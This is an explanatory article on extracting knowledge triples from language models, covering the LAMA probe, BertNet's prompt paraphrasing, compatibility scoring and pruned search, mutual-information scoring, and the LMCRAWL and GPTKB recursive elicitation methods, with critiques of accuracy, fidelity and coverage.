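# What knowledge triples extracted from a language model can and cannot reveal about it

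## What triples are and how they are meant to explain a language model

A knowledge triple is a statement made up of a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, as in (Paris, capital of, France). Public databases such as Wikidata store facts in this form. Since 2019 researchers have also used triples to inspect language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They question a model automatically, sometimes millions of times, and record its answers as triples that people can search, count and compare with other sources. Nobody can read a model's stored information directly, so the researchers hope to learn something about the model from these triples.

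### Language models and the probabilities they assign

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Its behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, the model predicts words in a huge body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct words more probable. BERT-large, a Google model from 2018, has 340 million weights, and later models have billions. These weights allow a model to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but nobody can look up that fact in them as they would look up a row in a table. Instead, people can give the model a piece of text, called a prompt, and see what it predicts.

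Models differ in what they learn to predict. A left-to-right model, also called a causal model, predicts the next word from the words before it. OpenAI's GPT models work this way. A masked language model such as BERT fills in hidden words, and it uses the text on both sides of the gap to do so. (Strictly, both kinds work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words.)

A left-to-right model gives a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it:

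$$P(w_1,\dots,w_N)=\prod_{t=1}^{N}P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Such products quickly become tiny, so researchers usually take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum called the log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the text. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) gives an example in which a sentence about the capital of Uganda is scored with four different cities: −6.2 with Kampala, −7.1 with Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 with Thimphu and −9.8 with Buenos Aires. Kampala, the correct answer, scores highest. If these are natural logarithms, its lead of 0.9 makes the true sentence only about two and a half times as probable as its nearest rival.

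Masked models such as BERT do not produce a sequence of next-word predictions to multiply, so Wiland and colleagues compute a substitute. They hide each token in turn, take the log-probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and add up the results. When a word has several tokens, they also hide those after the one being scored, because the end of a word tends to make its beginning easier to guess.

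### Triples and knowledge bases

A knowledge base is a stored collection of triples that people can query. The tail of one triple is often the head of another, so the collection can also be drawn as a network of entities joined by relations, called a knowledge graph. Wikidata, a knowledge base that volunteers maintain, holds 113 million entities and 1.62 billion statements, according to a comparison in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024).

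In a knowledge base, the query (Dante, born in, ?) returns either an entry or nothing. A prompted language model gives some probability to every word in its vocabulary, including irrelevant ones like "cheese" as well as Florence and Rome, so whoever extracts the triples has to decide which probabilities count as the model having the fact.

### The LAMA probe

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) say that a model knows a fact if it can predict the hidden tail entity in a sentence that expresses the fact. Later work started from this definition. Their test, the LAMA probe (for LAnguage Model Analysis), starts with a triple from an existing source. The researchers write a template for each relation, such as "[S] was born in [O]", then replace [S] with the head entity and leave [O] blank. The model ranks about 21,000 candidate words, the vocabulary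 shared by all the tested models. The usual score is the share of triples for which the model ranks the right word first.

Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, for example, was born in Florence. BERT-large gave Rome and Florence each a log-probability of −1.8, or roughly 17 percent, followed by Naples at −1.9 and then Milan and Bologna. The triple scores zero because Rome came first, by a margin too small to show after rounding, even though the model had evidently learned something about Conti, or at least about Italian names.

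On about 34,000 facts from 41 Wikidata relations, BERT-large put the right word first 32.3 percent of the time. It did much better on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" (74.5 percent) than on relations where many heads go with many tails (24.3 percent). The result became famous because BERT, with no training for the task, nearly matched a conventional system that extracts triples from text. That system scored 33.8 percent after Petroni and colleagues fed it sentences known to express the tested facts and gave it generous help with matching names.

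These numbers are now out of date, and they were always less reliable than they looked. A baseline that ranks words by how often they are the answer for a given relation scores 22 percent on the same facts. Wiland and colleagues point out that "Antarctica" is the right answer to 72 percent of the questions about which continent a place is on. The probe could also be too strict. For "Germany shares a border with", the listed answer is Poland, so Denmark is marked wrong. The probe also allows only single-token answers, which rules out Bandar Seri Begawan.

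Petroni and colleagues cautioned that BERT may answer correctly only because it has learned which names tend to appear together. They also found that a different template for the same relation could produce better or worse results, and concluded that the probe measures a lower bound on a model's factual knowledge. The approach still spread, and *Give Me the Facts!* (Youssef, Koraş and colleagues, 2023) lists 44 datasets for testing models on facts, some built specifically to check whether the answers stay the same when the prompt is paraphrased.

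### From testing known triples to harvesting new ones

All such tests begin with a fact that somebody already has. This makes them easy to mark, but they cannot turn up anything that is missing from the answer key. Hu and colleagues call this an availability bias, a term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, because researchers learn only about topics that the test's designer thought of. When they let GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, list facts freely, it produced many about art periods and people's hobbies. Existing knowledge bases do not cover those subjects, so a test built from those knowledge bases would have missed them.

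Harvesting specifies less in advance and gets the rest from the model. *BertNet* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) defines a relation with one prompt and a few example pairs, then searches a model for more entity pairs that fit it. In the GPTKB project, Hu and colleagues specify little more than a starting entity. They ask the model for everything about it, then do the same for each entity named in the answers. This produced 101 million triples from GPT-4o-mini. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a second run, which extracted 100 million triples from the larger GPT-4.1 for $14,000.

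An open-ended harvest has no answer key to show which triples are correct, and checking a hundred million of them is a research problem in its own right. Missing triples are also hard to interpret. If (Dante, born in, Florence) is absent, the model may lack the fact, the search may have ended too early, or the prompt may not have drawn it out. A LAMA-style test would at least give a direct answer for that triple and that wording, which is a reason to keep both methods.

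### Beliefs and epistemic twins

Researchers who extract triples from a language model usually want more than a collection of facts. Hao and colleagues argue that triples which a model has "consistently recognized across varying prompts" can count as its underlying "beliefs" about the world, and they call the resulting graph a symbolic interpretation of the model. Their argument depends mainly on the consistency across prompts. Whether that is enough to call the triples beliefs depends on how much they reflect the wording of the prompts rather than the model.

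Hu and colleagues are more relaxed about the vocabulary. They use "knowledge base" because it is the field's term, but consider "belief base" just as good because their collection contains false statements and statements that contradict each other. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) compare the field's use of "knowledge" with philosophers' definitions and find it inconsistent. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) define a model's knowledge as what they observe in its output. This behavioural reading of a triple is the safest and least ambitious.

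The most ambitious proposal comes from Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Twins*. There are two established ways of studying a model. Benchmarks measure its performance on preset tasks, and mechanistic interpretability traces its outputs back to particular weights. They argue that both are confined to the experimenter's "hypothesis space", because experimenters can find only what they know to look for. They propose a third approach, which is to build a large, human-readable symbolic approximation of the model, called an epistemic twin, and search it.

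Suppose a model has absorbed a false rumour about the mayor of a small town. No benchmark has a question about this mayor, and no interpretability researcher would think to look for the weights involved. But a large enough set of extracted triples might contain the rumour, and the mayor could find it by searching for a name. Because of uses like this, *GPTKB Studio* (Giordano, Hu and Razniewski, 2026) compares the twins with model cards, the short descriptive documents that developers publish alongside a model. It cites a proposal that twins should eventually ship with models in the same way, as material for auditors.

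The argument seems right about benchmarks, but it is less clear that harvesting escapes the hypothesis space altogether. Researchers still choose the starting entity, the wording, the number of facts to ask for and the triple form itself. The GPTKB prompt has the model return an empty list if the subject is not a named entity, so the triples are about people, places, companies and films. Hu and colleagues say that their count leaves out linguistic and procedural knowledge. A harvest will not contain what a model has learned about writing code or about when to refuse a request. It also consists entirely of outputs and doesn't describe the computation behind them. An epistemic twin built this way approximates only the facts a model states when asked to list facts, which is much less than the whole model.

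### Accuracy, fidelity and coverage

Even within those limits, whether one can trust the triples depends on three measures, and a set of triples can do well on one and badly on another. Accuracy is the share of extracted triples that are true of the world. Fidelity is how well a triple reflects the model, whether or not the triple is true. Coverage is the share of what the model could correctly or consistently state that the extracted triples include.

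A triple can be inaccurate about the world but faithful to the model. Suppose a model has learned that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, when she was born in Warsaw. It completes "Marie Curie was born in" with "Kraków", gives the same answer when asked directly and when asked in French, and includes Curie when a user asks for famous scientists from Kraków. Extraction then yields the triple (Marie Curie, born in, Kraków). An editor should delete this triple from an encyclopedia, but deleting it from a description of the model would hide an error that an auditor wants to find.

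A triple can also be true but misrepresent the model. A second model might answer Kraków to nine wordings of the question out of ten, and Warsaw only to the one the harvester happened to use. Comparing the resulting triple with Wikipedia would not reveal the problem, because that comparison measures only accuracy. Checking fidelity requires questioning the same model again in other ways.

Giordano and colleagues' tool, GPTKB Studio, lets anyone build a knowledge base from a model of their choice. They intend it for inspecting a model's statements, which may be false, and they deliberately keep the false ones. In one of their examples, a triple from GPT-6-Luna gives San Francisco's Transamerica Pyramid "Two wings near the base", but the wings are near the top. Giordano and colleagues describe this as something the model believes. They may well be right, but a single triple shows only that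 the model produced the statement once.

Coverage is the hardest of the three to measure, because nobody has a full list of what a model could state. Giordano and Razniewski measured something close to it by asking 20 models to list everything they could about a sample of Wikipedia subjects, then comparing the answers with facts from Wikipedia and the web. No model returned more than 35 percent of those facts. The missing facts probably include some the model never learned and some it learned but did not list, and only the second kind counts against coverage. For instance, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski interpret this as a sign of deliberate abstention rather than ignorance.

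Researchers have presented both the LAMA probe and the later, larger collections of triples as lower bounds on a model's knowledge, because better prompts would bring out more. That is reasonable as long as the triples reflect information the model held before it was prompted, but models make up some triples in response to the prompt. When Giordano and Razniewski asked DeepSeek V3.2 about 100 things that do not exist, such as an International Airport of Andorra, it produced 1,944 triples about 43 of them. Such triples make a collection larger without reflecting any more knowledge, so its size can't be treated as a lower bound until someone has estimated how many of its triples the model made up.

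## Searching a model for entity pairs that fit a relation

BertNet has to find both entities in a pair, whereas a LAMA-style test leaves out only the tail. Hao and colleagues start from a prompt such as "The potential risk of A is B" and a few example pairs, called seed pairs, such as (eating candy, tooth decay). The prompt gives the relation's general meaning, and the seed pairs clear up ambiguities, such as whether B should be a kind of harm or a percentage. Five seed pairs per relation were enough. A user can make these up in a few minutes, so the method also works for relations that no existing knowledge base contains. The output is a ranked list of up to 50,000 new pairs for each relation.

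The algorithm first rewrites the prompt in at least ten ways. It then searches the model for pairs that score well across the rewritten prompts.

### Rewriting the prompt

Because a model's answers vary with the wording, pairs found with a single prompt may reflect the prompt more than the model. To reduce this risk, the algorithm inserts a random seed pair into the prompt to form a sentence, such as "The potential risk of eating candy is tooth decay". It then uses GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, to paraphrase the sentence. If the result is "Eating candy may lead to tooth decay", the algorithm replaces the two entities with A and B to get a new prompt, "A may lead to B". It paraphrases the new prompts in the same way until it has at least ten.

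A new prompt is kept only if its edit distance from the others, the number of small changes needed to turn one string of text into another, is large enough. This removes prompts that are spelled almost the same, but not those that mean almost the same. For example, two of the published prompts for "potential risk" refer, in slightly different words, to a study that found a link between A and an increased risk of B. The filter also doesn't remove paraphrases that have drifted away from the relation, because their wording is usually quite different from that of the other prompts.

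Quite a few of the prompts drifted from the relation they were meant to express. "Eating too much A can cause B" works only for food. "If you have B, you may be at risk for A" swaps cause and effect. Another prompt mentions cavities, a detail from the candy example that doesn't belong in a general template. For a relation between companies and what they sell, one prompt describes a Japanese manufacturer with headquarters in Yokohama, which fits Nissan and few other companies. For "separated by the ocean", two prompts name the Tasman Sea, so they fit Australia and New Zealand but hardly any other pair of countries.

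These details are a problem for fidelity because GPT-3 is not the model under study. If BERT fills the gaps in the Yokohama sentence with Nissan and cars, GPT-3 has supplied part of the information in the resulting triple. Some outside help is hard to avoid, since BERT isn't built to write paraphrases. Preparing the wordings separately also has the advantage that different models get the same candidate prompts, because the code that Hao and colleagues released stores the paraphrases with each relation before the user chooses a model. Even so, the triples extracted from BERT show how it responds to GPT-3's descriptions of a relation.

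Fixed prompts also create bad grammar. With the original seed pair, one of the sentences above becomes "Eating too much eating candy can cause tooth decay". A model may well give that sentence a low probability because of its grammar, not its claim about candy and teeth. Feldman, Davison and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, had the same problem when they used BERT to judge whether triples were true. They wrote several versions of the sentence for each triple, with different templates, articles and verb forms, and used a second model, GPT-2, to select the most natural one. For (musician, CapableOf, play musical instrument), GPT-2 gave "a musician can play a musical instrument" a log-likelihood of −2.9, against −5.7 for "musician can playing musical instrument".

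They then checked 100 of the chosen sentences from each of their two experiments. In one, BERT separated true from false triples less well when the sentence was ungrammatical. In the other, people rated triples from 0 to 4, and the average was 3.22 when the sentence expressed the triple correctly and 1.18 in the 12 cases where it did not. For example, (golf, HasProperty, good) became the misleading sentence "golf is a good". The numbers are small, but the pattern makes sense because BERT scores the sentence, and that score is evidence about the triple only if the two mean the same thing. BertNet puts every pair into the same set of prompts without correcting the grammar for each one, and relies on having many prompts to average out the resulting errors.

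### Scoring a pair against one prompt

The algorithm needs a number for how well a pair fits a prompt. Hao and colleagues call it the compatibility score. For a head $h$, a tail $t$ and a prompt $p$, it is

$$f(\langle h,t\rangle,p)=\alpha\log P(h,t\mid p)+(1-\alpha)\min\{\log P(h\mid p),\ \log P(t\mid p,h)\}$$

with $\alpha = 2/3$. To compute it, the algorithm hides both gaps and takes the probability that the model gives to the head. It then fills in the head and takes the probability of the tail. In the prompt "A is the place for B", for example, it would look up "library" with both gaps hidden, then "study" with "library" in place. An entity of two tokens, such as "study room", needs an extra step, in which the algorithm fills in "study" and looks up "room".

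The first term of the formula is the joint log-likelihood, which is the sum of the two log-probabilities:

$$\log P(h,t\mid p)=\log P(h\mid p)+\log P(t\mid p,h)$$

The second term is whichever of the two is lower. Suppose one pair has log-probabilities of −2 for the head and −5 for the tail, and another has −3.5 for each. Both have a joint log-likelihood of −7. Their scores are

$$\tfrac{2}{3}(-7)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-5)\approx-6.33 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{2}{3}(-7)+\tfrac{1}{3}(-3.5)\approx-5.83$$

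so the balanced pair wins. MixLab's *Black boxes know a lot*, a plain-language account from the group behind BertNet, explains that the second term is there to make sure that no single step has too low a probability.

With $\alpha = 2/3$, the formula simplifies to the lower log-probability plus two thirds of the higher one. This favors balanced pairs fairly mildly. A pair with −3.8 for each entity would get the same score as the (−2, −5) pair, although its joint log-likelihood of −7.6 makes it a little over half as probable.

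It is less clear that the score should reward balance. Log-probabilities of (−2, −5) for the head and tail get the same score as (−5, −2). In the first case, the head is likely, but the model then gives the tail a probability of under 1 percent. In the second, the head is unlikely, but given that head, the model gives the tail a probability of about 14 percent. The second case looks more like knowledge, and most specific facts follow its pattern, because any particular composer or village is unlikely to fill a blank, even if the model can reliably name the composer's birthplace.

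### Weighting the prompts

The compatibility score has two uses. The first is to decide how much each prompt should count, since some of GPT-3's paraphrases are poor. The algorithm scores all the seed pairs with each prompt and takes the average, $s_p$. A softmax function then turns these averages into positive weights that add up to one:

$$w_p=\frac{e^{s_p}}{\sum_q e^{s_q}}$$

A prompt that reverses the relation should get a low weight, because tooth decay doesn't usually cause people to eat candy. The weights come from the model under study, so they also correct for some of GPT-3's influence, but they can't remove all of it. The seed pair given to GPT-3 to write a paraphrase is also one of the five used to score that paraphrase, so a prompt that fits only that pair still scores somewhat higher for it.

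The second use is to score new pairs. The consistency score of a pair is the weighted average of its compatibility with all the prompts:

$$\text{consistency}(\langle h,t\rangle)=\sum_p w_p\, f(\langle h,t\rangle,p)$$

The formula does less than its name suggests, partly because softmax exaggerates differences between log scores. If nine of ten prompts have the same average and the tenth's is three points higher, the tenth gets 69 percent of the total weight. The search would then depend mostly on one wording, which is what the paraphrasing was meant to prevent. Short and generic prompts may well dominate in this way, though Hao and colleagues do not discuss how the weights were distributed.

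The other reason is that an average measures the level of the scores, not how much they agree. Suppose two prompts have weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A pair that scores −4 on the first and −12 on the second has a consistency of −6.4. A pair that scores −6.5 on both has a consistency of −6.5, so it ranks lower even though its two scores are identical. Since Hao and colleagues base their talk of a model's "beliefs" on consistency across prompts, publishing the spread of each pair's scores alongside the average would have helped readers distinguish pairs that score moderately well with every wording from those that score very well with only one.

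### Finding good pairs without scoring them all

In principle, the algorithm could now score every possible pair and keep the best. RoBERTa, a version of BERT that Facebook trained for longer and on more text, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. If each entity is a single token, there are about 2.5 billion (50,265²) possible pairs, and the algorithm would have to score each one with at least ten prompts.

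The arithmetic is kinder than this for single tokens and much worse for longer entities. A masked model gives probabilities for its entire vocabulary each time it fills a gap, so one run per prompt covers all the heads, and one further run per head covers all the tails. That makes about 50,000 runs for each prompt, which is slow but possible. But Hao and colleagues allow one or two tokens for each entity. With two tokens in both places, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations, and no shortcut of this kind makes them manageable. (Two tokens are still not enough for Bandar Seri Begawan, so the method can't harvest the capital of Brunei under its full name.)

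The algorithm therefore makes a first selection with a simpler score and applies the full one only to the pairs that pass. The simpler score is the minimum log-likelihood, which is the second term of the compatibility score, averaged over the prompts with the same weights. Suppose the user wants 100 candidates. The algorithm keeps the best 100 found so far in a heap, a data structure that always has the lowest-scoring entry at the top. If that entry has a score of −5 and the algorithm tries a head with a log-likelihood of −6, every pair with that head will score −6 or lower, because the score is a minimum. The algorithm can skip all of those pairs. When a complete pair scores higher than the top entry, it replaces that entry, and the score needed to enter the heap rises.

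The joint log-likelihood would also allow pruning, because adding another entity can only lower it. But a pair's joint log-likelihood is never higher than its minimum, so the hundredth-best joint value is never higher than the hundredth-best minimum, and fewer heads would be pruned. With the minimum as the score, harvesting one relation from the large version of RoBERTa takes about an hour on a single GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card.

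The pruning loses nothing as long as the algorithm drops only the pairs that contain the failed word. Hao and colleagues explain that such a pair could never score higher than those already in the heap. If the algorithm also skipped the remaining words for that gap, the order in which it tries them would matter. Trying them from most to least probable would be safe, since every remaining word would fail too. In another order, such as vocabulary order, an improbable word early on could end the search before it reaches a good one.

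The search is still an approximation, as Hao and colleagues acknowledge, because it selects candidates by their minimum log-likelihood but ranks them by their compatibility score. A pair with log-likelihoods of (−1, −6) has a minimum of −6 and a compatibility score of −6.67. A pair with (−5.5, −5.5) has a better minimum, −5.5, but a much worse compatibility score, −9.17. If there is room for only one of them among the candidates, the search keeps the second and discards the first, despite its better compatibility score. A large number of candidates makes this less likely to affect the top of the list, but pairs may be missing nearer the bottom because of the approximation.

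### Deciding where the list ends

After the search, the algorithm ranks the candidates again by the full consistency score. Even bad pairs get a score, so the list needs a cutoff. Hao and colleagues use two rules to set it. The simpler one, which they call "50%", keeps the top half of the list. For a relation such as "capital of", which they say should have no more than about 200 valid pairs, half of a list of several thousand would be mostly errors.

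The other rule is meant to adapt to the relation. It keeps every pair that scores above 10 percent of the k-th best score. The resulting collection is called base-10 when k is 10 and base-100 when k is 100. Taken literally, this rule can't work, because the scores are weighted sums of log probabilities and so are negative. If the tenth-best pair scores −6, the threshold is −0.6, and a balanced pair would need a probability of about 70 percent for each entity to exceed it. The rule would exclude the tenth-best pair and nearly all the others.

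Hao and colleagues did not apply the rule this way. They used base-10 to harvest triples for 20 relations taken from ConceptNet, a crowd-sourced database of common sense, and got 6,741 triples, or about 337 per relation. Base-100 gave 24,375. The most likely explanation is that they converted the scores back from logarithms first. Taking ten percent of a likelihood subtracts 2.3 from its logarithm, so the threshold in the example would be −8.3. The rule would then keep any pair at least a tenth as likely as the tenth-best one, which is sensible and would explain why base-10 keeps far more than ten pairs. But MixLab gives the rule as 0.1 times the score and doesn't mention a conversion. The instructions for Hao and colleagues' released code don't settle the matter either, because they have the user choose how many pairs to search for and how many prompts to use but include no setting for the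 10 percent rule.

The cut-off determines which triples the harvest includes. The "50%" rule gave 230,028 triples for the same 20 relations, 34 times as many as base-10, and human judges accepted a much smaller share of them. The number of facts RoBERTa is claimed to "contain" about these relations would therefore depend more on the threshold than on RoBERTa.

### Relations with three entities

The method extends easily to relations such as "A can do B at C". The algorithm fills in the three entities one after another, each conditional on those before it. For entities $e_1$ to $e_n$, the natural form of the compatibility score is

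$$\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(e_i\mid p,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})+(1-\alpha)\min_i \log P(e_i\mid p,e_1,\dots,e_{i-1})$$

The pruning still works with three entities, because adding the third can lower the minimum but never raise it. It is also more necessary, since there are about 127 trillion combinations even if each entity is a single token.

Hao and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, to obtain (skier, ski downhill, mountain) for "A can do B at C" and (actors, dialogue, portray characters) for "A needs B to C". Each result has three entities as well as a relation, so these are not triples in the usual sense. Splitting the first into two ordinary triples, (skier, can, ski downhill) and (skier, is at, mountain), would lose the connection between the activity and the place.

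The sample output that Hao and colleagues published with their code is less tidy. For a relation whose seeds include (developer, computer, code) and (people, money, live), the top 20 results include the reasonable (university, student loans, pay tuition). They also include (small boats, small waves, float away), (small boats, small waves, float along) and (small boats, small waves, float safely), which take up three places but express one idea. That idea is weak, since boats do not need small waves to float away.

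### Common words and mutual information

The scoring rule causes this repetition. A joint likelihood is high when both entities are common and easy to predict, even if they have little to do with each other. Hao and colleagues limit the effect by letting each entity appear at most ten times in a relation. This increases variety, and the 6,741 triples in base-10 contain 6,107 different entities. But the cap doesn't change the scores, so a common word still gets its ten places before a rarer one gets any. Variants such as "young child" and "young children" can also both appear. In relations where many heads share a tail, the cap removes correct answers too. A search for the continent each country is on could return at most 70 triples, ten for each of the seven continents.

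Feldman and colleagues had used a different score, pointwise mutual information, which corrects for how common a word is. It compares the probability of the tail when the model can see the head with its probability when the head is hidden:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(t,h\mid r)=\log p(t\mid h,r)-\log p(t\mid r)$$

Here $r$ is the relation. A positive value means that the head makes the tail more likely, and a value near zero means that the model would have predicted the tail anyway. The invented numbers below are all logarithms and illustrate how far the two methods can disagree about "The potential risk of A is B".

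| Pair | Head | Tail, head visible | Tail, head hidden | BertNet compatibility | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (life, death) | −3 | −3 | −2.8 | −5.0 | −0.2 |
| (eating candy, tooth decay) | −8 | −2 | −7 | −9.3 | +5.0 |

BertNet's score ranks (life, death) well above (eating candy, tooth decay) because "life" and "death" are both easy guesses. Mutual information reverses the order, because in the model's predictions "life" makes "death" slightly less likely, while "eating candy" makes "tooth decay" about 150 times more likely. Mutual information is therefore more informative about what the model has learned about candy.

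To handle entities of several words, Feldman and colleagues hide all the words of the tail, fill in the one that the model finds most probable, and repeat until none are hidden. For a ferret in a pet store, "store" may be filled in before "pet". They then do the same with the head hidden throughout. In theory, mutual information is the same in both directions, but BERT's estimates are not, so they also compute it with the head and tail exchanged and average the two results.

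Feldman and colleagues tested the score in two ways. In the first test, BERT had to separate 1,200 true ConceptNet triples from 1,200 false ones, made by replacing part of a true triple at random. It reached an F1 score of 78.8 out of 100, while the best model trained on ConceptNet reached 89.2. F1 combines the share of accepted triples that are true with the share of true triples that are accepted. In the second test, they scored 3,000 candidate triples from Wikipedia, and two people rated the top 100 from 0 ("Doesn't make sense") to 4 ("Generally true"). The average rating was 3.00, compared with 2.61 for the best model trained on ConceptNet. They conclude that a method not trained on any one knowledge base may generalize better to new material.

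That may be right, but the experiment gives only modest support to mutual information itself, because their best results came from a modified version of it. They multiply the first term by a number, λ:

$$\mathrm{PMI}_\lambda(t,h\mid r)=\lambda\log p(t\mid h,r)-\log p(t\mid r)$$

This equals ordinary mutual information plus (λ − 1) times the log-likelihood of the tail given the head. The best λ was 1.55 in the first test and 4 in the second. At 4, the score is mutual information plus three times the log-likelihood, so the likelihood contributes most of the score and the correction for common words is fairly small. The value of 4 was also chosen by comparing human ratings of the top 100 triples for ten different settings, so the 3.00 is somewhat inflated. The wording of the sentences was supposed to matter but made little difference in one comparison. Joining the parts of the triple, as in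 "ferret at location pet store", earned 2.95, a difference well within the margin of error.

Mutual information is unreliable on its own because it can be very high for two rare words that occur almost only together, even if the sentence that joins them is false or odd. One of the top triples in the Wikipedia test was (vector bundle, HasProperty, manifold), which Feldman and colleagues count as true but hardly common sense. A mixture of the two scores is probably better than either alone, and the right mixture seems to depend on the task. *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Term Definitions* (2021) also uses Feldman and colleagues' score to judge candidate triples, alongside two scoring models that need training.

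Hao and colleagues mention this line of work only as a way to filter triples collected elsewhere, which is fair, since Feldman and colleagues do not search for pairs. Using mutual information throughout BertNet's search would break the pruning, because a head that scores poorly by itself can score very high with the right tail, so the algorithm could never safely drop it. BertNet could still use a mixed score when it ranks the candidates for the second time. This would take little extra computation for single-token tails, because one run per prompt with both gaps hidden gives the second term for every tail in the vocabulary. The mixed score would move pairs like (life, death) down the list, but it would not bring back the unusual heads that the first selection had removed.

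In another of the published samples, the seeds (chicken, fly), (dog, swim) and (long-distance runner, sprint) belong to the relation "A can do B but is not good at it". The first result that Hao and colleagues list is (dog, fetch), and (frog, swim) and (brawler, fight) are also in the top 20. But dogs are good at fetching, and frogs swim very well. The search found words that go together, largely without regard to "not good at". Mutual information would probably rank these pairs just as highly, because "dog" makes "fetch" more likely in almost any sentence. Catching the error would require scoring each pair with the opposite prompt, "A is good at B", and keeping it only if the original prompt scored higher. Neither method includes that comparison, so a high-ranking pair may show that a model associates two entities without showing that it associates them through the relation in the triple.

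## Building a knowledge base by questioning a model recursively

BertNet works only if researchers can read the probability that a model assigns to words they choose. They can do this easily with RoBERTa, which anyone can download and run. The strongest commercial models run on their developers' machines, and outsiders reach them through an API, which takes prompts and returns answers. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one such API, users can get log-probabilities only for tokens in the model's output. They cannot put "eating candy" and "tooth decay" into a sentence and look up its score. With newer models, even the output probabilities are usually missing. A user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quotes the GPT-5 series error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models".

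Recursive elicitation, the method behind GPTKB, needs only a model's answers to questions, not its probabilities. The entities named in one answer become the subjects of the next questions. Unlike BertNet, this method also doesn't require anyone to define each relation in advance.

### LMCRAWL

*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models* (Cohen, Geva and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method called LMCRAWL to address this limitation. The user supplies only a seed entity, such as Alan Turing, and GPT-3 generates the relations and objects that complete the triples.

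The program first prompts GPT-3 for the relations that apply to the entity. The prompt contains seven worked examples from Wikidata, such as the painter René Magritte followed by relations like "place of birth", "spouse" and "field of work". It ends with the new entity, and GPT-3 continues the pattern. GPT-3 can also generate relations that Wikidata doesn't use. For the Boston Celtics, a basketball team, it generated "championships", which led to the triple (Boston Celtics, championships, 17).

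The program then asks for the tail entities of each relation, again with worked examples, such as "Johnny Depp # children" with the answer "Jack Depp # Lily-Rose Depp". GPT-3 also rewords each relation in three ways and suggests up to three other names for the head entity. The program repeats its questions with these variants and accepts a tail only if at least two wordings of the relation produce it.

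To reduce errors, Cohen and colleagues let GPT-3 answer "Don't know". They found questions that it got wrong and put five of them into a prompt with "Don't know" as the answer, alongside five questions that it got right. One of the "Don't know" questions asks for the mother of Kristin von der Goltz. The correct answer, Kirsti Hjort, appears in an earlier version of the same prompt, so the example teaches GPT-3 to answer "Don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong.

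On 20 entities that Cohen and colleagues used for development, the "Don't know" option raised the share of true triples from 77.5 to 82.9 percent but cut the number of true facts per entity from 12.5 to 10.2. Adding both kinds of paraphrase raised the number to 13.0 and the share to 88.3 percent. Either kind of paraphrase alone lowered the share by about two points, but results varied so much between entities that a difference of this size means little. The full method made a bigger difference on 100 less familiar test entities, where 83.3 percent of its triples were true, compared with 54.6 percent for a version with neither paraphrases nor "Don't know".

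These are gains in accuracy, and the "Don't know" option may well reduce fidelity. Cohen and colleagues note that a model can err because it is unsure or because its training data was wrong, but they do not try to separate the two causes. If GPT-3 had firmly learned that Marie Curie was born in Kraków, the ideal outcome for LMCRAWL would be no triple.

Cohen and colleagues went only two steps out from each seed entity. More steps would have required more queries, and one wrong entity can lead to a whole branch of further mistakes.

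### One request per entity

LMCRAWL needs many requests. An entity with ten relations takes 30 requests for rewordings and 40 for tails, plus more for each alternative name. Hu and colleagues wanted to ask a model about millions of entities, so for the first GPTKB they dropped the separate relation step and asked for everything about an entity in one request.

Hu and colleagues prompt the model to return all the facts it knows about the subject as triples. They suggest "between 50 to 100 or more" for very popular subjects and "like 5 or 10" for less popular ones. They added these numbers because the model had returned lists of similar length for everyone, when they expected far more facts about Einstein than about most people. The model must return an empty list if it doesn't know the subject. Otherwise, it must include at least one triple with the relation "instanceOf", which states what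 kind of thing the subject is.

In early trials, the program asked about every tail and ended up collecting translations and other facts about language. Hu and colleagues therefore sort the tails into named entities, such as MIT, and literals, such as dates, numbers and descriptive phrases, and add only the entities to the queue. Existing software for this task is designed for whole sentences and did badly on isolated names, so they used GPT-4o-mini for the sorting too. Of the 101 million triples, about 37 million have an entity as their tail and 64 million have a literal.

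The search is breadth-first, so the program processes all the entities one step from the seed before those two steps away. Hu and colleagues started with the American engineer Vannevar Bush and reached MIT in one step, Alan Turing in two and Kyoto in three. The choice of seed matters little, since almost any well-known entity soon leads to the same densely connected set of others. In practice the program sends up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities at once, which disturbs the order. For a later version, described in *Introducing GPTKB to the Semantic Web*, Hu, Nguyen and colleagues recomputed each entity's distance from the seed after the run.

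The last stage is consolidation. The model never sees a list of approved relations, so it produced 788,000 different names for them, including "instanceOf", "isA" and "InstanceOf". To merge these, Hu and colleagues use an embedding model, a separate program that converts each name into a list of numbers so that names with similar meanings get similar lists. Each relation merges into the most similar of the more common ones if their similarity is above a threshold:

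$$\text{threshold}(r)=1.4\times\frac{\log(\text{uses of } r)}{\log(\text{uses of the most common relation})}$$

The similarity required to merge a relation is always between 0.75 and 0.95. Given that the most common relation has about 3.1 million uses in the finished knowledge base, a relation with fewer than about 3,000 uses merges at a similarity of 0.75, while one with more than about 25,000 needs 0.95. Rare names therefore tend to be merged more easily than common ones. This left 567,000 relations. The same procedure reduced 103,000 classes (types of thing) to 4,715.

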